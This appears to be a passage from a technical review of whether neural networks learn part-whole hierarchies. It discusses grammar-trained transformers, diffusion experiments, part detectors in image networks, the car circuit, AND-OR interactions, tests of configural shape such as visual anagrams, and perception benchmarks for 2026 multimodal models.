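*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) reports that whether each layer learns one level of a hierarchy depends on whether the tree varies between strings. Parley trained transformers to predict the last token of strings from a grammar with three levels. When every string had the same tree, a network with three layers learned one level per layer.

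When the tree varied, networks with 6 or 12 layers worked differently. Probes could read the highest-level symbol from about the middle layer onwards, and the later layers used it to refine the prediction of the last token. This resembles assembling a whole from its parts in the first half of the network, then predicting a part from the whole in the second. Three-layer networks never reached the best possible predictions on these strings.

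Parley also tracked the networks during training, testing them on strings in which every symbol expands into three, a shape found in only about 1 in 8,000 training strings. At first, the networks used only the two preceding tokens and couldn't tell whether the last token completed a pair or a triple. Their uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 3.4 equally likely symbols. Once they could recognise the previous triple, they could infer that the last token also completed a triple, and the uncertainty fell to about two symbols. It fell further as they learned the higher levels. At each stage, the probes could read the hidden symbol that, according to the theory, the network now needed.

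Theorists have also studied how large a transformer must be to represent a grammar. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) specify weights by hand for a transformer that gives almost no probability to ungrammatical next words. The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar rather than the length of the sentence, which can be exponentially larger. But the width of the layers grows with the number of possible tree shapes, and they acknowledge that this makes the bound loose for real English. Like the rewriting of deformable part models as convolutional networks, the construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

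### Whether real data has this structure

All these theorems assume that a grammar generated the data, so they show when a network can learn a hierarchy, but not that photographs or ordinary text have one. Cagnetta and colleagues offer a rough check using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in 10 classes. If the photographs have three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured these quantities for photographs, and the formula could fit a wide range of results, since two levels would give 250 to 2,250 examples and four would give 6,250 to about 506,000.

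Photographs also contain clues that the Random Hierarchy Model leaves out, such as the road under a car. If the road correlates with the label "car" more strongly than any one part does, the counting argument implies that a network needs fewer examples to learn to use the road. A network could then classify most cars without learning their part-whole hierarchy, even if that hierarchy is perfect.

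More direct evidence comes from diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images and can generate new images from pure noise. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added varying amounts of noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and had a diffusion model remove it. When they added only a little noise, the resulting image differed from the original only in its details. At about the halfway point of the noising process, the class of the object suddenly changed, but some details of the original survived in the new object. In one case, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. In another, a car became a sofa with armrests shaped like the car's headlights.

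The Random Hierarchy Model predicts this pattern. With moderate noise, the surviving symbols are enough to recover the class, because errors in one part can be corrected from its neighbours. Past a threshold, the class is lost abruptly, while the chance of recovering any one low-level symbol declines smoothly. Simpler models, such as a mixture of separate clusters, don't reproduce the whole pattern. However, Sclocchi and colleagues used the early and late layers of an image classifier to measure low-level and high-level changes in the photographs. This method assumes that the classifier's feature hierarchy reflects the structure of the image, which is part of what needs to be shown.

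A second set of experiments avoids this assumption by looking at which parts of the input change together. If noise alters a high-level part, everything beneath it should change as a block, and the blocks should be largest near the point where the class changes. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) reports such a peak in both images and text. In Wikipedia articles, changes were correlated over about seven or eight tokens when the noise hid 60% of the text, and over shorter distances when it hid a larger or smaller share. The control was artificial data in which nearby values are correlated but there is no hierarchy. In that data the blocks kept growing as the noise increased, so correlation between neighbours can't by itself explain the peak.

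The control rules out only one alternative. A model with a single layer of hidden parts, and no parts within parts, might also produce blocks that change together, and the experiments do not test for separate levels. They also do not show what the blocks correspond to. In images, a block is a set of neighbouring squares from a seven-by-seven grid, which may or may not match an object part such as a paw or a wheel. In text, Sclocchi and colleagues leave to future work whether the blocks correspond to grammatical phrases.

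## Part detectors in image networks and how object detectors use them

Photographs have no known grammar, so to find out whether an image network codes for wheels or paws, researchers have to compare its activity with parts that people have labelled. Early claims that networks learn parts rested mostly on the few images that activated each filter most strongly. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) counted how many labelled parts have a matching detector.

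### How many parts have a detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues studied a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers, that had been further trained to detect objects. They used labels for 105 parts of 16 kinds of object and tested every filter as a possible detector for every part. Wherever a filter's response peaked, they drew a box around the region of the image it takes input from. They counted the box as correct if its overlap with the labelled part was at least 40% of the total area they cover together.

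They gave the filters a lot of help:

- A fifth-layer filter takes input from most of the object, so a separate program learned to move and resize its box to fit each part.
- A search program looked for the combination of filters that worked best for each part.
- The network saw only crops around objects of the right kind, so a wheel filter couldn't lose points by responding to the background.
- The test photographs came from the network's own training set.

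The resizing mattered most. Without it, the best single fifth-layer filter for each part had an average precision of 6.1 out of 100, averaged over all parts. Resizing raised this to 19.0, and combining filters raised it to 24.2.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as present if its best combination of fifth-layer filters scored above 30. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. When they ignored false alarms and required only that the filters find more than half the examples of a part, 71 passed. Many filters therefore respond to a part but also to many other things.

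The network did well on a horse's torso (72.3) and a cat's head (59.1), and badly on an aeroplane's engine (7.0) and a person's foot (2.6). Larger parts generally scored higher, but wheels and human heads did well despite being small. They are also among the parts that best identify an object. When the researchers blacked out one part at a time, the object's score tended to fall most for the parts that the filters detected best. Part size could explain some of this, because blacking out a larger part removes more of the picture. The training task also made a difference. A version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as beaches, averaged 18.1 on the same test.

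In a second experiment, people looked at the ten images of each kind of object that most activated a filter and judged whether the filter picked out the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of filters picked out a part, 3% picked out background such as grass, and 10% picked out something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. The rest had no recognisable theme. These figures may understate how organised the network is, because people judged each filter separately for each kind of object, so a perfect detector of cats' ears would count as having no theme when they judged it on cars.

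By this standard, 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a detector. This test is easier than the first because it considers only a filter's ten strongest responses, and this probably explains why earlier researchers were more optimistic. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced Network Dissection, which scores single units by how well their active area overlaps with labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Network Dissection helped make comparison with human labels a standard way to study image networks.

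### Part features in vision transformers

A network may also spread its signal for a part over many units, in which case testing them one at a time will miss it. Much recent work therefore uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If *x* is the activity at one image patch, the autoencoder computes:

*z* = max(0, *W*(*x* − *b*))

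*x̂* = *Vz* + *b*

Each number in *z* is the strength of one feature, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from those features. Training adjusts *W*, *V* and *b* to minimise the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ

The dictionary has many more features than *x* has numbers, but the penalty keeps most of them at zero for any one patch.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) applied a variant of this method to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on 56,300 photographs of fish, then compared the features with ten labelled body parts in other photographs. The best feature for each part had an average precision of 54 out of 100, and seven of the ten parts reached 30, about the level that Gonzalez-Garcia and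 colleagues required. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Beattie and colleagues scored patches instead of boxes and studied only fish. But here too, parts that covered few patches were harder to find.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested trained autoencoders on photographs of birds labelled with details such as a spotted breast, and used an untrained autoencoder to account for chance matches. Features from the trained autoencoders matched the labels better than those from the untrained one, and groups of up to three features did better than single features. A linear probe trained on the labels did much better than any of these. The network's activity therefore holds information about these details that the autoencoders don't isolate.

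Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to change one detail of a bird at a time, such as replacing a solid breast with a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For one common type of autoencoder, features from larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some of those features probably tracked something that usually accompanies a spotted breast.

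The place where a feature is active can also be misleading. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The most important features for recognising a class included object parts and, usually, a feature the researchers call "Elsewhere". For rabbits, this feature is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, and it disappears when the rabbit is removed from the picture. A map of its activity would suggest that the network recognises rabbits by the grass around them. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) likewise warns that inspecting the patches where a feature is most active works only if the feature is tied to a location.

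Even features that follow parts outline them only roughly. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, note that grouping similar patches in DINO models divides an object into sensible parts without further training. But in more than 26,000 patches, they found that patches that straddle a boundary between parts had less distinct features, which blurred the boundary.

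Layer-by-layer probing has produced evidence of a feature hierarchy, though not of parts. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer trained mainly to classify images. Boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5, with an average precision of 0.83, compared with about 0.60 in a network with random weights. The error in estimating depth, the distance from the camera, was the same to four decimal places at layers 5 and 8, although Sanghavi places the best layer for depth at layer 8 and treats the gap between the two layers as the central finding. Better evidence that boundaries become readable before depth is that boundary detection had almost peaked by layer 3, when depth estimates had made only about a fifth of their eventual improvement.

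### Naming and outlining parts

Multimodal models, which combine an image network with a language model, can answer questions about parts in words. *PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can both name an object's visible parts and outline them. Its main test set has 1,068 images with 862 kinds of part, including specialised ones such as the spraying rig on an agricultural plane. The model chooses among five lists of parts, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The outline score is the average overlap between the model's outlines and the human ones, from 0 to 100. The table shows results before and after further training on other images with labelled parts. PLUM is Blume and colleagues' own model.

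| Model | Correct list, before (%) | Correct list, after (%) | Outline score, before | Outline score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-13B | 21.9 | 30.7 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| PixelLM-13B | 35.0 | 16.5 | 6.8 | 36.8 |
| GLaMM | 48.6 | 30.1 | 5.3 | 36.6 |
| PLUM | 60.2 | 42.1 | 14.5 | 36.2 |

The extra training greatly improved the outlines but made three of the four models worse at choosing the right list, so naming and outlining parts seem to be fairly separate skills. Two specialised outlining programs scored only 11.5 and 13.5 even when given the correct names, so poor naming doesn't fully explain the poor outlines. These results date from May 2025 and cover fairly small models, so they don't show what leading multimodal models of late 2026 can do.

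A correct name can also come from general knowledge. Blume and colleagues note that models sometimes list parts they know from text that an object should have, such as a fin on a fish. All four models named the object more accurately after listing its parts, and listed the parts more accurately after naming the object. A language model could get the same benefit from having read that biplanes have two pairs of wings, so these gains don't establish that the models construct wholes from parts or parts from wholes.

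Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested several models of this type on images with labelled parts of people and six kinds of animal. For each image patch, they read off which words the language model's internal activity favoured. The correct part name typically ranked near the top of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word fragments, at least for the best patch in each part.

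They then blocked the patches of one part, such as a cat's tail, from receiving information from the rest of the image. When they did this in both the image network and the language model, the part name usually fell far down the ranking, though a person's leg remained easy to identify. Blocking the information in only one of the two had a much smaller effect, because the other could supply the missing context. Many part signals in these models therefore depend on the surrounding object. This resembles the gamma process in an AND-OR grammar, which predicts a part from the whole, and it complicates the idea that a network first finds the parts and then assembles them.

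### The car circuit

The car neuron in InceptionV1 is still one of the clearest examples of an object detector built from part detectors, because its weights show how it combines the parts. Olah and colleagues call a set of connected features like this a circuit. The connection between two features is a small grid of weights, one for each position of the earlier feature relative to the later one. If the weight at a position is positive, the earlier feature raises the later neuron's activity when it appears there, and if the weight is negative, the feature lowers that activity.

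Three features from earlier layers matter most to the car neuron. Windows raise its activity when they appear near the top of its field of view and lower it when they appear near the bottom, while wheels do the reverse. A detector for car bodies also raises its activity, especially in the lower part. In a simplified version with weights of +1 and −1, an upright car would score 2, with 1 from its window and 1 from its wheel. A car with the wheel on the roof and the window underneath would score −2, which the neuron's non-linear step would turn into 0.

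A deformable part model also combines evidence for parts with evidence for the whole, and the car-body detector plays a role similar to its root filter. But the part model picks the best position for each part and subtracts a penalty for moving it, whereas the car neuron adds up evidence from every position. An extra window can therefore compensate for a missing wheel, and the neuron's output doesn't show which wheel contributed. The negative weights also let a wheel in the wrong place lower the neuron's output, whereas in a part model a misplaced wheel only fails to raise the score.

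This account has some gaps. Olah and colleagues get a single grid for each connection by multiplying the weights of two successive steps and ignoring a non-linear function between them. Their diagrams also leave out many smaller connections. They tested their understanding of the circuit for curve detectors, which are simpler and appear earlier in the network, by using it to set new weights by hand, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. They offer no such test for the car neuron.

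The next layer mixes the car signal into dog neurons, an example of what Olah and colleagues call superposition, in which a layer stores features as overlapping patterns across shared neurons. Suppose one neuron detects dogs facing left and another detects dogs facing right. A car could activate both, and a later layer could detect the car when both are active. But that layer would also wrongly detect a car in a picture of two dogs facing each other. In a layer with *n* neurons, only *n* patterns can be completely independent, but the number that are almost independent grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, as long as few of them appear together.

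Superposition also makes circuits harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them could represent 25 relationships.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off filters in AlexNet's fifth layer to measure how much its outputs depend on part signals. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters had a clear individual effect on the score for a given kind of object. Switching off these filters together lowered the average score from 69.2 to 20.6, while switching off all the others lowered it only to 40.4. People had matched about 40% of the influential filters to a part, compared with 7% of all filters.

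This is good evidence that recognition depends partly on filters that respond to parts. But switching off a filter also removes its response to everything else, and many of the influential filters responded to pieces of parts, groups of parts or nothing recognisable. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) ran similar tests on a newer convolutional network that identifies aircraft. Some sparse autoencoder features matched aircraft structures and were relevant to the network's answers, but some responded to several different things and most gave only a rough location.

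Probe results can differ from the results of interventions like these. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activity at an object's patches could change the answer, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe read the count from those patches with more than 90% accuracy, but changing their activity no longer affected the answer. Similarly, the layer where a probe detects a wheel most easily may not be the one where the network uses it.

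### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies how parts of the input combine without looking at individual neurons. The researchers mask regions of an image, or words in a sentence, and record how the output changes. If *v*(*S*) is the network's score when only the regions in set *S* are visible, the AND interaction of *S* is:

*I*_AND(*S*) = Σ over all subsets *L* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*L*)

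Here |*S*| is the number of regions in *S*. For two regions, the formula takes the score with both visible, subtracts the score for each one alone, and adds the score with neither. The result is the effect of showing the two together. The formula comes from game theory, where it is called the Harsanyi dividend and measures what a group of players gains by cooperating. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) treats the regions as the players and the network's output as their reward.

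The OR interaction measures an effect that appears when at least one region in the set is visible. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, define it for any non-empty set by removing regions from the full set *N*:

*I*_OR(*S*) = −Σ over all subsets *L* of *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|) × *v*(*N* without *L*)

In a made-up example, a network gives an image a car score of 7. Masking everything except the wheel gives 1, and masking everything except the window gives 2:

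| Visible regions | Car score | AND interaction | OR interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Window | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 7 | 4 | −4 |

Both columns of interactions add up to 7, and both reproduce the score for every combination of visible regions. In the AND version, the wheel and window contribute 4 more together than separately. In the OR version, each contributes a lot, and a negative interaction corrects for the overlap. Li and Zhang divide the output between the two types to minimize the sum of the interactions' absolute values. By that measure, the AND version is better here, with a total of 7 compared with 15 for the OR version.

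An image with 10 regions has 1,024 possible AND interactions. The group's main claim is that only a few of these are usually large in a trained network, and that those few nearly reproduce the network's behaviour on that image. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports this pattern in experiments, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) aims to prove that it usually emerges in well-trained networks. The group therefore describes the large interactions as concepts the network has learned.

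A short, accurate list of interactions is useful, but the method doesn't justify calling the entries concepts. As the example shows, the same scores can be written as different sets of interactions, and Li and Zhang choose between them partly for brevity. The result also depends on what replaces a masked region, since a dark patch where a wheel should be may still look like a wheel. A more basic problem is that the method measures only inputs and outputs. A network that only compares images with stored pictures of whole cars has no wheel signal, yet it would show a strong AND interaction between the wheel and the window. The interactions describe behavior that a part-whole hierarchy would have to explain, but they don't show that the network has one.

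### Whether different objects share part detectors

Some of AlexNet's filters respond to the same part in different objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters that detect wheels on both cars and bicycles, whereas a deformable part model learns separate wheel filters for each vehicle. They also found another filter that responds to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. They suggest that it may respond to some property the three have in common that people don't recognise. Another possible explanation is superposition, in which the network uses one filter for unrelated features to save space.

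Reuse also requires the network to use these shared signals to recognise different objects, and the evidence for that is weaker. Each of the 16 kinds of object had about nine influential filters, which would make roughly 144 if none were shared, but there were 105 different filters. Some filters therefore affected more than one kind of object, but most of the influential ones were specialised. Even similar vehicles relied on different parts. Blacking out a wheel or door lowered a car's score the most, while buses depended mostly on their windows.

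It is also unclear how common circuits like the car detector are. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and another simple type of feature in several convolutional networks, including AlexNet, but they call their evidence for similar features across networks "anecdotal", and it doesn't include car circuits. They chose examples they could explain. After studying neurons for thousands of hours, they believe most are understandable. In contrast, people found no theme in most of AlexNet's filters. The two groups used different networks and different standards, and a neuron that makes sense after long study could easily seem to have no theme when judged from ten pictures. Vision transformers add another difficulty, because attention changes how patches combine between images, so there is no fixed grid of weights showing where the wheels should be.

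## Whether vision models use the arrangement of parts

A network could classify many photographs correctly by counting small local features and ignoring where they are. Whiskers, fur and a paw suggest a cat wherever they appear. Such a network fails the arrangement requirement, however good its part detectors are. Deformable part models avoid this problem by lowering the score when a part is away from its expected position, but training a network to name objects doesn't force it to learn anything similar.

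### Recognising objects from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks with almost no access to the arrangement of parts. They started with the convolutional network ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square of the image. The new network, BagNet, scores each square separately for every class and averages the scores over the whole image.

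BagNets did surprisingly well on ImageNet photographs, which were 224 pixels wide. Using squares 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image's area, the network had the correct class among its five best guesses 87.6% of the time. With squares 17 pixels wide, it did so 80.5% of the time, about the same as AlexNet. Some of the useful features weren't part of the object. For example, BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold a tench up for the photograph.

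A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without using any arrangement that extends beyond 33 pixels. To test whether ordinary networks also ignore these larger arrangements, Brendel and Bethge used a program that scrambles a photograph into a texture while roughly preserving its local features. The accuracy of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network from 2014, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on the scrambled images, while people found many of them much harder to recognise. The program doesn't work with ResNets, so this result covers only one type of network.

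Another test covered more networks. In a BagNet, masking several well-separated patches at once has the same effect as adding up the effects of masking each one alone. If *f* is the network's score for a class:

*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with all the patches masked) = Σᵢ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with patch *i* masked)]

A picture of five loose wheels would therefore give a BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. For VGG-16, the two sides of the equation were closely correlated when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker for deeper and more accurate networks, so even in 2019 the better networks combined information from distant parts of the image to some extent.

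### Texture and wrongly joined silhouettes

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) used pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that people chose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials.

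This measure is relative, so a network can improve its score by getting worse at texture without getting better at shape. Doshi and colleagues showed the problem by removing the conflicting texture from the background of the pictures. The shapes were unchanged, but the measured preference for shape rose substantially across 86 networks.

Baker and Elder (2022) changed the arrangement instead. They cut silhouettes in half across the middle, mirrored one half from left to right, and rejoined the halves. This preserves most of the local outline but makes the overall shape wrong. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) report in *MindSet* that people recognise these figures much less often than the originals, while networks typically recognise both about equally well. The test doesn't work for symmetrical shapes, because mirroring half of one changes nothing.

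Networks showed some sensitivity to form. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* found that networks classified silhouettes better than pictures of glass objects, but far worse than people do. In Baker and Elder's study, changes meant to make networks more like the brain didn't make them sensitive to the arrangement of parts. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), Elder speculated that networks would need training on a wider range of tasks than naming categories.

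### Two animals from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a stricter test using visual anagrams, which are pairs of images made of the same 16 square pieces in different orders. In one order the pieces show a wolf, for example, and in the other they show an elephant. A diffusion model makes both images at once from the same random noise:

1. It predicts what noise to remove from the image to make it look more like a wolf.
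2. It rearranges the 16 pieces and predicts what noise to remove to make the result look more like an elephant.
3. It puts the pieces of the second prediction back in their original order, adds the two predictions together, and uses the total to update the image.

Repeating these steps gradually produces pieces that work in both pictures. The full set has 72 pairs showing nine kinds of animal. A model's configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer to both images in a pair, so it would score zero.

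The table compares this score with accuracy on ImageNet, counting only the network's first guess:

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching images with text | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Unlabelled images | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| BagNet-17 | Labelled images | 55.1 | 1.4 |

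The first three are all vision transformers. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many anagrams. The best models approached the score of people who saw each image for three-quarters of a second. ResNet-50, which showed a strong preference for texture, scored 16.7%.

This fits Elder's guess that the training task matters, but the models also learned from different collections of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Doshi and colleagues examined three methods that increase a model's measured preference for shape over texture, including training on images with altered textures, and none raised the configural shape score by much.

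Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network might recognise the animal from those. The low BagNet scores are a check on this shortcut, because BagNets can detect these small patterns and still do little better than chance. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so the check doesn't rule out larger features that span two or three pieces without covering the whole animal.

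### How the better models combine the pieces

DINOv2 divides each image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. To see what the score depends on, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could attend to one another. In one condition, each patch in a chosen layer could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it. In the other, it could attend only to patches farther away.

When DINOv2's middle layers could attend only to nearby patches, its score dropped sharply. Blocking only the nearby patches made little or no difference. Early and late layers depended less on distant patches, as did the ordinary ViT-B/16. These causal interventions are good evidence that DINOv2 solves the anagrams by combining information from distant parts of the image, mainly in its middle layers.

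A comparison of internal activity shows a related change from layer to layer. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar a model's activity was for three types of image pair:

| Pair | Same pieces? | Same animal? |
|---|---|---|
| A wolf and an elephant that form an anagram | Yes | No |
| A wolf and an elephant from different anagrams | No | No |
| Two wolves from different anagrams | No | Yes |

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with images and text, image pairs with the same pieces were the most similar. Just past the middle, pairs showing the same animal began to become more similar. By the last layers, sharing the same pieces made no difference to similarity. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces were the most similar at every layer.

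Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, report that high-scoring models preserve information about position into deeper layers, while attention changes each patch's content to reflect its surroundings. Removing the influence of those surroundings in the middle layers made the score fall sharply.

Together, these results show that some networks meet the arrangement requirement, at least for whole animals. They provide much less evidence about parts, because the pieces are arbitrary squares. One square might show part of a wolf's ear in one picture and part of an elephant's leg in the other. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly examine how objects are composed of parts. A network that compared each image with stored pictures of whole animals would also do well on it.

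### Cutting an object at its natural joints

An older experiment tests more directly whether networks divide objects into the parts that people see. People find it harder to pick out a broken object among intact copies when the break is at a natural joint, such as where a hammer's handle meets its head, than when it is somewhere else. An object broken at a joint evidently looks more like the original to them.

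Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, looked for the same pattern in networks. They measured the distance between a layer's activity for the intact object and its activity for each broken version, then calculated:

part index = (*d*ᵤ − *d*ₙ) / (*d*ᵤ + *d*ₙ)

Here *d*ₙ is the distance for the natural cut and *d*ᵤ the distance for the unnatural one. If *d*ₙ were 4 and *d*ᵤ were 6, the index would be 0.2. Any positive value matches human perception. In VGG-16, the index was positive in the middle layers but negative in the later ones. An untrained copy of the network showed no such decline, so learning to classify objects seems to have caused the decline.

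A second experiment used intact objects that could be divided into either natural or unnatural parts. The natural parts are better than the unnatural ones at predicting how different two whole objects look to people. In most layers of VGG-16, the natural parts had little or no such advantage. Jacob and colleagues concluded that none of the five networks they tested handles object parts as people do.

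That conclusion depends partly on their choice of layer. They counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last layer, because the network uses that layer to choose a category. But a network could represent a hammer's handle and head in its middle layers, use them to recognise the hammer, and then discard them. The positive index in VGG-16's middle layers is only weak evidence that VGG-16 does this.

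Biscione and colleagues built a new version of the experiment for MindSet, a toolbox that adapts 30 findings from psychology for testing networks. Each original image shows two shapes touching at a point. One altered version separates the shapes at that point, and another cuts through one of them. They ran only nine of the 30 experiments, and this wasn't one of them, so their results don't answer the question for newer networks.

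Biscione and colleagues tested whether 15 networks, including several vision transformers, respond to relations between parts as people do. People are more likely to confuse two figures if a part has moved but kept its relation to the other parts, such as staying above its neighbour, than if that relation has changed. None of the networks' activity showed this pattern clearly, even in the layer where the effect was largest. A network can therefore be sensitive to position without giving special weight to relations such as "above" and "below".

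Results on partly hidden shapes were more encouraging. People treat a square partly covered by a disc as a complete square. Jacob and colleagues found no sign of this in the five older networks, whereas Biscione and colleagues found some evidence of it in the newer ones. Better training may explain the difference, but the newer study also chose different layers, which made an effect easier to find.

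### Left and right in vision-language models

Many vision-language models turn an image into one vector and a caption into another, then measure how similar the two are. A model could do this well by checking that the image contains the things the caption mentions, without checking how they are related. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes several tests for this. ARO, from 2023, includes captions with swapped adjectives, such as "an open cat and a crouching door". SugarCrepe uses a language model to write wrong captions that sound natural, so that odd wording doesn't reveal which captions are wrong. What's Up uses 820 photographs of objects in controlled positions.

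Some of these weaknesses persist. When *Auto-Comp* (2026) swapped the positions of two objects, nearly all the models it tested were much better at telling above from under than left from right.

The cause may be how the models compare images with text. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested image search with pairs of images that contain the same two kinds of object in opposite positions. It replaced the usual similarity score with a simple calculation that finds the patches most relevant to each object's name and compares their average positions. Without further training, this calculation ranked the correct image above its reversed counterparts an average of 87% of the time for horizontal relations and 84% for vertical ones, an improvement of 28 to 44 percentage points. The models' patches therefore contain usable information about position that the usual score doesn't use.

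The correction works only in limited conditions. When the search covered the whole collection of images, the correct image ranked first less than 4% of the time. The calculation also requires the two objects and their relation as inputs, and extracting these from an ordinary sentence lowered the horizontal result to about 63%.

All of these tests concern whole objects, such as a cup to the left of a plate. A handle on the side of a cup is a harder case because the model also has to separate the part from the whole. Several newer benchmarks test parts directly. *PARSE* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about which part of one object touches which part of another. It creates the wrong answers by swapping in random objects and parts, so a model might eliminate some just by knowing what usually touches what. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) makes the task harder with questions about which pieces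 connect, and in what order, in videos of furniture assembly. *SpatialProbe* (2026) includes questions about which way a part points and whether two block shapes fit together into a solid cuboid. For 1,454 of its questions, it also edits the model's internal activity, which can help show whether the model uses the spatial information it holds.

### Where frontier models stand

The most capable models of late 2026 answer most simple visual questions correctly, but not always reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The visual questions involve tasks such as counting objects, reading signs and following arrows, so they measure whether a model perceives a picture accurately. None of the exam's questions are about parts.

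The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct over the whole exam, then the estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, for three types of question:

| Model | Single attempts, all questions | Maths and algorithms, all 16 | Spatial, all 16 | Vision, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 92.5 | 84.0 | 73.9 |
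| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 70.8 | 33.4 | 30.5 |

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The largest group, 31%, came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% came from miscounting. Switching Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its reliability by 42.4 points on maths and algorithms but only 3.1 points on vision. If a model misreads where an arrow points, reasoning for longer may not correct the mistake.

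Perception is also a weak point in other recent tests, though scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of failures across 24 models to visual perception. On *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of the questions within three attempts, and 27.5% of those about counting. The same model answered 96.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single attempt. Su and colleagues removed questions that current models had mastered, while Kelly and colleagues selected the questions for *Humanity's First Exam* mostly with models from earlier in 2026. Both sets favour questions that models get wrong, so neither score measures how often the model errs on everyday pictures.

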